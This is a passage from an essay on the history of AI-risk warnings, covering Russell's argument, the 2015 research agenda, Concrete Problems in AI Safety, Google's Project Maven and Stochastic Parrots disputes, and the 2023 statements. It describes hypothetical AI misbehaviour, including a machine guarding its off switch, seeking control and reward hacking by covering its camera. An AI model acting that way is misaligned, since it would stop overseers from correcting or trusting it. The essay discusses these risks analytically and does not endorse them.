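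The other two groups discussed problems that seemed closer: privacy, criminals who might use AI to improve computer viruses, legal liability for a machine's decisions, and machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. Joseph Weizenbaum had earlier raised a concern similar to the last of these.

About five years later, Selman recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had felt no great urgency because warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed alarmist. Most of the people making the case in 2009 were outside AI, but the description leaves out Turing, Norbert Wiener, and Good, who had evaluated an early neural network for IBM. The panel did have one lasting institutional result. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced his new long-running study of AI's effects on society back to the panel.

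### Russell's version

Selman reported that by then a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. They had become less confident that the danger was remote, though they had found no new argument for it. He said the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work. Earlier researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, and neural networks could now supply it. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on a scale the field had never seen.

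Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the danger at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, did more than any other builder to make concern about it respectable. He put his case briefly in a reply to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had attacked the idea in 2014.

In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier compared belief in an all-powerful AI to a superstitious kind of religion that distracted people from practical questions. He asked readers to imagine cheap drones that hunt and kill people. He argued that it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm had launched them, so society should worry about the drones, not the algorithm. This is sensible advice about drones, but it helps less with a program that works through systems people already depend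 on and cannot simply ban, such as banks and power stations. In slides on common misconceptions, Russell wrote that an AI would not need an army of robots to affect humanity, because an internet connection was enough.

Russell's own argument did not require an intelligence explosion, consciousness or malice. It can be set out in four steps:

- Designers give a machine an objective, and the machine makes decisions that achieve it well.
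- The objective may not match what people want, because human values are very hard to pin down.
- A sufficiently capable machine will try to keep running and to acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.
- A highly capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could therefore do irreversible harm.

Russell explained the second step mathematically. If a machine controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program could control a greenhouse's heat, water and lighting with the sole objective of growing as many tomatoes as possible. If leaving the lamps on all night produces one more tomato, the program will leave them on, regardless of the electricity bill or the neighbours' sleep. The owner can then change the objective. Russell's third step explains why this might not work with a much more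 capable machine, which cannot achieve its objective if somebody switches it off. Turing had mentioned the power switch without considering that a machine might have a reason to protect it.

This is close to Wiener's 1960 argument about goals, but Russell proposed a different remedy. In another piece for Edge, he complained that AI researchers had followed economists and statisticians in treating the objective as coming from outside, so they never blamed the AI system for a bad objective. He wanted the field to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" rather than intelligence alone. He described this as part of AI researchers' work, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. Wiener's remedy might have required slowing down. Russell wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed infeasible and misdirected.

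### The letter and the five problems

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference on AI's future and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people signed it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes the research the letter called for, starting with unemployment, the liability of driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy.

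They then divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validity means making sure that a system that meets them doesn't behave in unwanted ways. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible could do so by repeatedly dumping out its dirt and picking it up again. Security covers deliberate attacks. Control covers whether people can still fix a system after they have built it wrong and switched it on.

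Russell and colleagues turned only then to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. They admitted that researchers disagreed widely about the chance of success, but argued that few could confidently call it negligible. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They compared a modest investment in safety research to home insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably not burn down. The analogy undersells their proposal, since insurance only pays for the damage, while safety research might prevent the disaster. But it suited a small request, because a small chance of disaster is enough to justify some grants, whereas a halt to AI research would need a much stronger case.

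The money arrived quickly. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that month, and by July it had chosen 37 research projects to support.

In June 2016 six researchers made the subject easier still for their colleagues to take up. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. A cleaning robot can illustrate all five of their problems:

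- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because its objective mentions only dirt.
- **Reward hacking.** It loses points for every mess it sees, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable supervision.** Its owner can't inspect every room, so it must learn from occasional checks.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out new ways to clean, it must not put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean offices and now has to work in a factory.

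Here is how the language changed in about fifty years:

| | The machine | The harm | The remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1959 and 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" that designs its successors | "Extermination", if things go badly | Build it early, and give it the aim of serving people |
| Russell and colleagues | AI systems, from driverless cars to machines that surpass people | "Potential pitfalls" | Fund research in many fields |
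| Amodei and colleagues | "Real-world AI systems" | "Accidents" | Solve five technical problems |

The description of the harm no longer included extinction, and researchers no longer had to believe in an ultraintelligent machine to study it. A company could hire people to work on accidents without telling its customers or shareholders that its product might end civilisation. A student could build a small simulated world, show that a program misbehaved in it and publish a fix, without taking a position on what AI would be like in 2100. Some students soon did. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark paper and describes later work on side effects. In one test, a program must cross a simulated room without doing anything it can't undo. In another method, the program treats its objective as an incomplete guide to what its designers wanted.

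But the word "accident" covers only machines that do something their owners did not intend. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objected that researchers were treating a political problem as a technical one. He imagined that researchers had solved every technical part and that superintelligent machines did exactly what their owners, companies competing to grow, wanted. Those companies might still wreck the environment, drive wages down to subsistence and eventually stop paying even their shareholders. His scenario makes the strong assumption that governments would do almost nothing to stop them. But he was right that solving the five problems would not prevent it. The priorities that Russell and colleagues published had included inequality, weapons and law, and *Concrete Problems* kept only the technical part.

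The request for research succeeded, since funders paid for the work and researchers did it. Few of them had to give anything up, because a company that sells robots already wants them not to break vases. Russell's larger proposal, to change what the whole field was trying to build, had much less effect. Most researchers went on making systems more capable, and safety became a speciality alongside that work. The people who gave the warning had contributed to this outcome by asking for research, which the field could easily take on without changing its goal.

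### Overpopulation on Mars

Many researchers still thought the subject was a waste of time. Ng, by then chief scientist at Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point about priorities was reasonable, because people who try to solve a problem centuries early will probably misunderstand it. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe when they arrived. They disagreed about whether the danger would come long after success or together with it. Yampolskiy (2021) added in *AI Risk Skepticism* that making AI safe might take even longer than making it powerful, in which case a distant deadline is no reason to wait.

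Other critics were ruder. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that opponents were treating the debate itself as illegitimate, citing an American think tank that called Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He thought many critics were attacking film plots, in which machines hate people, rather than the serious argument, which was about machines that are indifferent to them. Yampolskiy collected dozens of similar insults. But he also called some of his opponents "deniers" and made it harder to doubt the argument in good faith by comparing them to people who reject climate science. He conceded that the evidence about future superintelligence was weaker because nobody could test it.

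Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had written about safety in the 1990s, when he and Daniel Weld said that society would reject autonomous programs without "some credible means of making them safe". In September 2016 he tried to settle what experts thought with a poll, published in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had written to 193 distinguished researchers honoured as fellows of AAAI, and 80 had replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought people would achieve it.

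| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that for 92.5% of the fellows superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, answered in the same magazine that November with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and that he had said so in his book. He had argued that superintelligence could be disastrous whenever it came and that people should start preparing well in advance, an argument Etzioni's poll didn't address.

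Their reply is convincing, because the poll question was about timing and the headline was about a threat. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500 and looked forward to it. Three-quarters of those who replied thought it would happen eventually. The poll does show that hardly any expected it within 25 years, which was useful evidence against claims that it was imminent. Other surveys of researchers in those years produced earlier dates for human-level AI, though that is a lower standard than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

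### Worried people start companies

Some of the people who took the danger most seriously were building AI themselves. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology.

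Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop its development, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "someone other than Google" should do it first. In December they and several researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. It promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, free from the need to make money for investors.

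The founders' reasoning had some merit. If somebody is going to build a dangerous machine, it may be better for a careful person to do it, and safety researchers can learn more from the most capable systems than from toy examples. Two of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems* later helped start Anthropic, another frontier lab. But a new lab, even a careful one, also gives the others a reason to hurry.

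Suppose a careless company would reach superintelligence alone, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful rival enters, and the race leaves both with less time for testing. The chance of catastrophe is now 26% if the careless company wins and 12% if the careful one does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls slightly, to 19%. If the careful company has only a one-in-three chance of winning, the risk rises to more than 21%. The founders had to guess all of these probabilities, and they had an interest in believing they would win.

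DeepMind's founding also shows how one worried group can prompt another. Its founders feared AI, and their success inside Google was Altman's reason for starting a competitor. Good had expected such competition, though between countries, when he wrote in 1998 that people could not keep the machines from taking over.

Outsiders found it hard to say whether these companies were reducing the danger or adding to it. Yampolskiy warned that people whose careers and stock options depend on AI cannot judge its dangers impartially, but in the same paper he cited DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence that the world was starting to take safety seriously. Both observations were fair, since the companies employed some of the first full-time AI safety staff and hired many more people to make AI powerful. Their founders agreed with Turing and Wiener about the danger, but their plan was closer to the one Good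 proposed in 1965 and later regretted, which was to build the machine early and try to make it docile.

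## Google's staff on military contracts and language models, 2018–2025

Google employed many of the researchers who made machine learning useful in the 2010s. Between 2018 and 2020, some of its staff gave the company two well-known warnings. Thousands of employees objected to a military contract, and Google gave up the contract. A small group of researchers then criticised large language models, which Google was building into its search engine, and two of them lost their jobs.

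### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to speed up the analysis of drone video. Google supplied machine-learning software that labelled buildings and other objects in the footage, which helped Air Force analysts pick out targets. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, and many Google employees knew nothing about the project until late February 2018.

In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google's cloud business, warned colleagues by email that the Maven deal was "red meat to the media", according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). A sales executive wrote that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months and that spending would grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's future revenue, though it may have been the Pentagon's budget for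 the whole programme. The executive also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, which included a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. When the news came out, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that the deal was worth "only" $9 million.

Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (The Washington Times, 2018). They warned that Google would otherwise damage its image and its ability to compete for talent. Shane and Wakabayashi, in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100 signatures in early April, dozens of them from senior engineers. By May, nearly 4,000 people had signed and about a dozen were resigning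 (Gizmodo, 2018). The signers were fewer than 6% of the 70,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review, and was meant to save lives and spare analysts tedious work. This addresses the fear that a machine would decide whom to kill, but the signers objected to building technology for war at all. Google also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the Pentagon could use without its help. Norbert Wiener's refusal to share his missile paper in 1947 was open to the same objection, since the researcher could get the paper elsewhere. But according to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, Google's engineers were also working with military users to improve the product.

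On 1 June 2018 Greene told employees that Google would not seek another Maven contract. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. The existing contract ran until March 2019. The Intercept (2019) reported that another company then took over and used Google's ordinary cloud service for some of the work. In October 2018 Google also stopped bidding for the $10 billion cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles.

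### The pledge on weapons

Pichai had published those principles in June 2018. In them, Google promised not to design or deploy four kinds of AI:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance that breaks international norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or the accepted principles of international law

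Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The employees won most of what they asked for, and Google gave up a contract and a chance at a much larger one. Among the warnings since Wiener's, this was the first that the people in charge clearly acted on.

Under the pledge, Google could still argue that a program for sorting video has sorting as its principal purpose, even if an officer uses the results to choose where to drop a bomb. Google's own review teams decided such questions. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to Israel's government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the companies agreed not to deny their services to particular government bodies. Google said the work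 was not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses, but under these terms it would have struggled to refuse the defence ministry.

In early February 2025 Google removed all four promises. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that they had still been on its website on 30 January. Google justified the change in *Responsible AI* by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies now published their own guidelines. It also cited a global competition for AI leadership, which it believed democracies should win, with companies and governments working together to support national security. Google still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

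The argument about competition supports democracies having military AI, but not necessarily Google making it. The argument about general-purpose technology is stronger than critics might allow. A chatbot's principal purpose isn't to injure anyone, so Google could perhaps have sold one to the Pentagon without breaking the wording of its 2018 promise. Google wrote that promise when military customers still needed software built specifically for them.

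### The protest of 2026

Staff tried again in April 2026, when Google was close to letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, signed an open letter, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, arguing that employees might never learn of harmful uses. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reported that the letter later had about a thousand signatures.

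Google signed anyway, and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The contract allowed any lawful use. It included a statement that nobody should use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, complained that Google could not veto uses and had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

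A director resigned in June over the contracts, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026). Turner published his own account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, in July. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October. She told Breese that when she shared news articles about Nimbus on internal channels, Google deleted any that contained the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language. She had also signed an agreement never to disparage the company. In early November, after she had broken it, Google told its British staff that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. The contract that staff had protested against stayed in force.

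### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from the words around them. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, worked with the linguist Emily Bender and others on a paper asking whether such models could be too big. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had four main concerns:

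- **Cost.** By one estimate, training a model while searching for its best design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. People in poor countries would suffer most from climate change and benefit least from models that worked best in English.
- **Training data.** Companies were collecting more text from the internet than anyone could check. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users were men. The makers of another dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which would also remove pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other.
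- **Misdirected research.** Models scored well on tests of language understanding without, in the researchers' view, understanding anything. Effort spent on making them bigger might therefore bring nobody closer to machines that did understand.
- **Convincing text.** People read meaning into fluent text even when nobody meant anything by it. The researchers called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Extremists could use one to fill message boards with imaginary supporters. Readers could also trust fluent mistakes, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because a translation program had turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

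Joseph Weizenbaum had met a version of the last problem with ELIZA, but ELIZA could not write an essay.

Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh the costs before starting a project, to collect only as much data as they could document, and to look for alternatives to ever larger models. Google would have had to change course to follow this advice. Its BERT model had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns during training, and its Switch-C model of 2021 had 1.57 trillion. A company that followed the advice when its rivals did not might also have fallen behind them.

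### The review and the two departures

Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, told staff that she had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline instead of the standard two weeks, Columbia Journalism Review reported. He said the reviewers thought it "ignored too much relevant research", including work related to the ethical problems it raised, according to Fortune (2020). Gebru's team replied that Google had approved many papers without two weeks' notice.

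Gebru then set conditions for staying. According to VentureBeat, Dean wrote that Gebru had said she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". He wrote that Google accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her, and MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate. Even by Dean's account, Gebru had proposed agreeing on a date later, so Google at least chose when she left.

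Dean's criticism of the paper is hard to judge from the version published in March 2021, since the authors could have revised it before then. That version does discuss smaller models and more efficient training. If the draft left them out, the authors could have added a few paragraphs, so asking them to withdraw the whole paper looks excessive. Google also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it already used a large language model for parts of its search results, as Fortune (2020) pointed out. That interest is a good reason to want reviewers from outside the company, though it doesn't show that the reviewers were insincere.

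More than 2,300 Google employees and 3,700 other supporters signed a petition protesting Gebru's firing. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had broken its security policies by moving confidential files out of the company. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Google's treatment of Gebru. The published paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender later credited Mitchell by her real name, along with three other people who had worked on the paper, in the slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021).

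Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure. Google also said it would grade executives partly on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff, according to NDTV. These measures concerned how Google treated its employees and did not change its plans for language models.

### What became of the four concerns

The request for documentation had the most success. Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues had already proposed the "model card", a short document that explains what a model is for, how well it performs under different conditions and where it may fail. OpenAI published one for GPT-3 in 2020, and leading companies now normally release something similar with a new model. But OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training data, and companies have generally kept their later datasets secret too. This is another case of absorption, because companies adopted a document about the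 finished model but not the limit on how much data to collect.

Companies also took up some of the paper's smaller suggestions, which they could follow while making their models bigger. Bender and colleagues had asked whether developers could put a detectable watermark in synthetic text, and had recommended that they imagine possible failures before starting work. Google's 2025 post mentions technology for tracing where content came from, and Google (2026) describes automated tests in which the company attacks its own models to find weaknesses.

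Later evidence has weakened the concern about misdirected research more than the others. Developers made language models much larger and trained them further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. The resulting systems write software and prove new theorems. The approach was clearly not a dead end, though people can still argue about whether the systems understand anything. Describing a language model as a parrot also fits these systems less well, because their training no longer consists only of predicting text.

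The concern about convincing text looks stronger than it did in 2021, given reports of people who became delusional or suicidal after long conversations with chatbots. Google researchers, including Dean, later calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was far too high. But companies have since trained much larger models and built enormous data centres to run them, so total energy use has grown even though each calculation uses less. Developers now train models to avoid most openly abusive language, but nobody outside these companies can inspect the datasets to see whose views are missing.

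### Why Google gave way only once

The number of employees who signed each petition explains less about the outcomes than it seems to. The petition for Gebru attracted well over half as many employees as the Maven letter, but its signers were protesting about how Google had treated a colleague, and nobody gathered thousands of signatures for smaller language models. Signature counts better explain the failure of 2026, when about a quarter as many people signed as in 2018, at a company that had more than doubled in size. They explain little about the reversal of 2025. Employees had needed a large campaign to win the pledge, but Google could remove it by editing a web page, and its staff could organise against the change only afterwards.

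The Maven protesters had power because Google needed engineers with their scarce skills and feared losing them to competitors. By 2025 it had less to fear. *Google workers hit back at CEO over layoffs* (Solon, 2023) reports that Google announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023 and that nearly 1,400 employees signed a petition asking for better treatment during the layoffs. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. This explanation fits the reversal well, but it needs a qualification for Gebru and Mitchell. Their skills were rare, but Google didn't need them to build larger models, so withholding their work would have put little pressure on the company.

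The size of the contract is a weaker explanation. Maven's first $15 million was trivial for Google, which must have made the contract easier to give up, but the $10 billion cloud contract was not. Military work was still a small business for Google in 2025. That July, five months after Google dropped the pledge, the Pentagon awarded it an AI contract worth up to $200 million, less than 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Google probably would not have changed a well-known policy for that sum unless it expected much more to follow.

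How close a warning came to Google's main product explains more about the company's response. Maven was a special job for one customer, and Google could drop it without changing anything it sold to the public. Language models were already part of its search engine in 2020, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that critics noticed the paper was aimed at technology underlying Google's core business. By 2025 Google was putting general-purpose models into nearly everything it made, and the Pentagon wanted those same models. A promise that had once meant giving up a side business would now have limited who could buy Google's most important technology.

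Other pressures grew over the same years, so one can't tell from Google's case how much of the reversal was due to this one. Rivals were willing to take the Pentagon's work in 2026, but they had also competed for Maven in 2017, so competition alone doesn't explain the reversal. The government had also become more willing to punish a refusal. Nolan reported that when Anthropic rejected the "any lawful purpose" terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic refused the terms even though it depends on its AI models even more than Google does.

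## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the statements of 2023

Geoffrey Hinton was working at Google when its staff protested against Project Maven and when Timnit Gebru lost her job. He had joined in 2013, when the company paid $44 million for a start-up he had founded with two of his students. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. In May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he was leaving Google and began to warn about what these programs were becoming. Bengio was giving a similar warning by then, though LeCun thought they were both wrong.

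### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton told the journalist Ben Lazarus that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on neural networks, he believed brains were better. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left Google partly because of his age and partly because he no longer believed this.

Hinton gave two reasons for the change. The first was that a large language model had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet stored far more facts than any person knows. He inferred that backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts that connection, might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. The second was that digital models can share what they learn. If 1,000 copies of a model are each trained on different documents for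 a day, they can combine the changes to their connections, and every copy gains from 1,000 days of training. People have to explain things to each other, which is much slower.

The first reason is weaker than the second. Language models may know more than people because they train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of that amount. The second reason is a fact about digital computers, and it holds whether or not backpropagation is better than the brain's method.

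Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that Hinton expressed regret about his life's work and feared it would be hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing it. Hinton also worried about jobs and a flood of convincing fakes, but mostly about loss of control. Like Stuart Russell, he argued that gaining more control over its surroundings would help a machine achieve almost any goal.

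Hinton revealed no secret and accused nobody at Google of wrongdoing, so he was not a whistleblower. He told Lazarus that he wanted to praise the company's conduct and would be more believable if he no longer worked there. He also said that employees of any organisation censor themselves, even if nobody tells them to. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he used to quote Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, on the appeal of a "technically sweet" problem.

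Hinton offered few solutions. He wanted many more researchers to work on controlling AI, but he thought a halt was unrealistic because other companies and countries would carry on. When CNN asked him about Gebru, who had given an earlier warning from inside Google, he dismissed her concerns as less "existentially serious" than his.

Bengio had less reason to censor himself, because he ran Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and did not work for a company that sold chatbots. He had expected human-level machines to be decades or even centuries away. After trying ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, he came to think five to twenty years was more likely. In an August 2023 essay, he described how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work might do great harm. That year he put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, in a remark quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent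 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

### A pause and a sentence

Bengio signed the first of the year's two statements in March, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. That letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that labs followed them. The letter also asked for lasting measures such as a regulator, watermarks, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

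Russell, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed the letter, which eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that most AI research would continue, people could keep using products already on sale, and only a very small group of companies would have to wait. OpenAI would have lost the most, because competitors could have used the six months to catch up with GPT-4. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. None of the leading labs announced a pause.

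The second statement, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its introduction, many experts found it difficult to voice such concerns, and the statement was meant to show them how many others shared their view. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of the three leading labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft executives also signed, but no Meta executives did.

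The statement could unite its signatories because it named a risk without proposing a remedy. Hassabis and a campaigner who wanted to ban large models could both sign it without giving anything up. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, went slightly further and called for guardrails, institutions and the kind of cooperation that had reduced nuclear risks, but he did not name a rule that any signatory would have to obey.

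### LeCun on the technology

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the discussion was premature. He argued that a language model's errors must build up because it produces one word (or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each word has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the model can never recover from an error. The chance that an answer of *n* words is still correct is then (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 words has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 words has a chance of about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that researchers would need a different design that could plan and had some model of the physical world. He thought they should wait until they had a design for a machine as clever as a dog before discussing how to make a superhuman one safe.

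The calculation is correct, but it applies only if the model never recovers from a mistake. Developers have since trained models to check their work and go back when something looks wrong. LeCun's forecast about language models has held up poorly, since they have now proved new theorems, although he can fairly say that developers had to add a good deal to the systems of 2023.

LeCun had two arguments that don't depend on this forecast. He compared AI safety to jet engines, which engineers made reliable by building them and fixing what went wrong. Most engineering works this way, but it requires that people survive the failures and can still correct the machine. David Parnas had made a similar objection to missile defence, which would have had no time for repairs. LeCun's other argument was that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, and a machine need not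 share this desire, however intelligent it is. He was right that intelligence doesn't imply ambition, but Hinton's argument requires only that a machine seek control as a means to some other goal. LeCun would therefore have to show that designers can reliably prevent this. He believed they could, by building limits into the machine's objectives, but nobody had yet done it for a very capable system.

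### Present harms

Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who are named on the "stochastic parrots" paper, answered the pause letter within days. The letter's first footnote had cited their paper as evidence of the risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence", though they had warned against believing that such programs were intelligent. They said the letter ignored harms that companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking people's data, filling the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would have imposed immediate costs on companies by making them disclose their training data, label what their models produce and answer for the results.

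Critics often argue that speculation about the future draws research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, a view reported in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The worry is reasonable, because a legislature can pass only so many laws in a session and politicians can appear concerned about risks in 2040 without upsetting any company today.

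Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in a 2025 paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people, some read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. People in every group remained more concerned about the present harms.

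This is good evidence that the two fears don't compete in a person's mind, at least for the few minutes after reading a headline. It doesn't show how officials divide their time or how foundations divide their money, which is where the critics expected the damage. The pause letter had also called for watermarks and liability, which would help with present harms. Its supporters could have worked with Gebru's group on those measures, but the two camps mostly argued.

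### The charge of self-interest

Other critics thought the warnings served companies' commercial interests. One charge was that talk of extinction advertises a powerful product, which applies much better to Altman than to Hinton, who had just given up his job. Another was that large companies wanted rules only they could afford to follow. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement, Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That autumn, Andrew Ng said big companies were using the fear of extinction to get rules that would crush open-source competitors, which let anyone download their models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for the same purpose. His own employer, Meta, gave its models away and so stood to lose from a licensing requirement.

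This criticism has some merit, because a licence with a high fixed cost favours a company that already has lawyers and billions of dollars, whatever its chief executive believes. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed a letter asking his competitors to stop. The worry persisted into 2026, when foreign-policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations placed regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the officials who are supposed to oversee them, among their top concerns.

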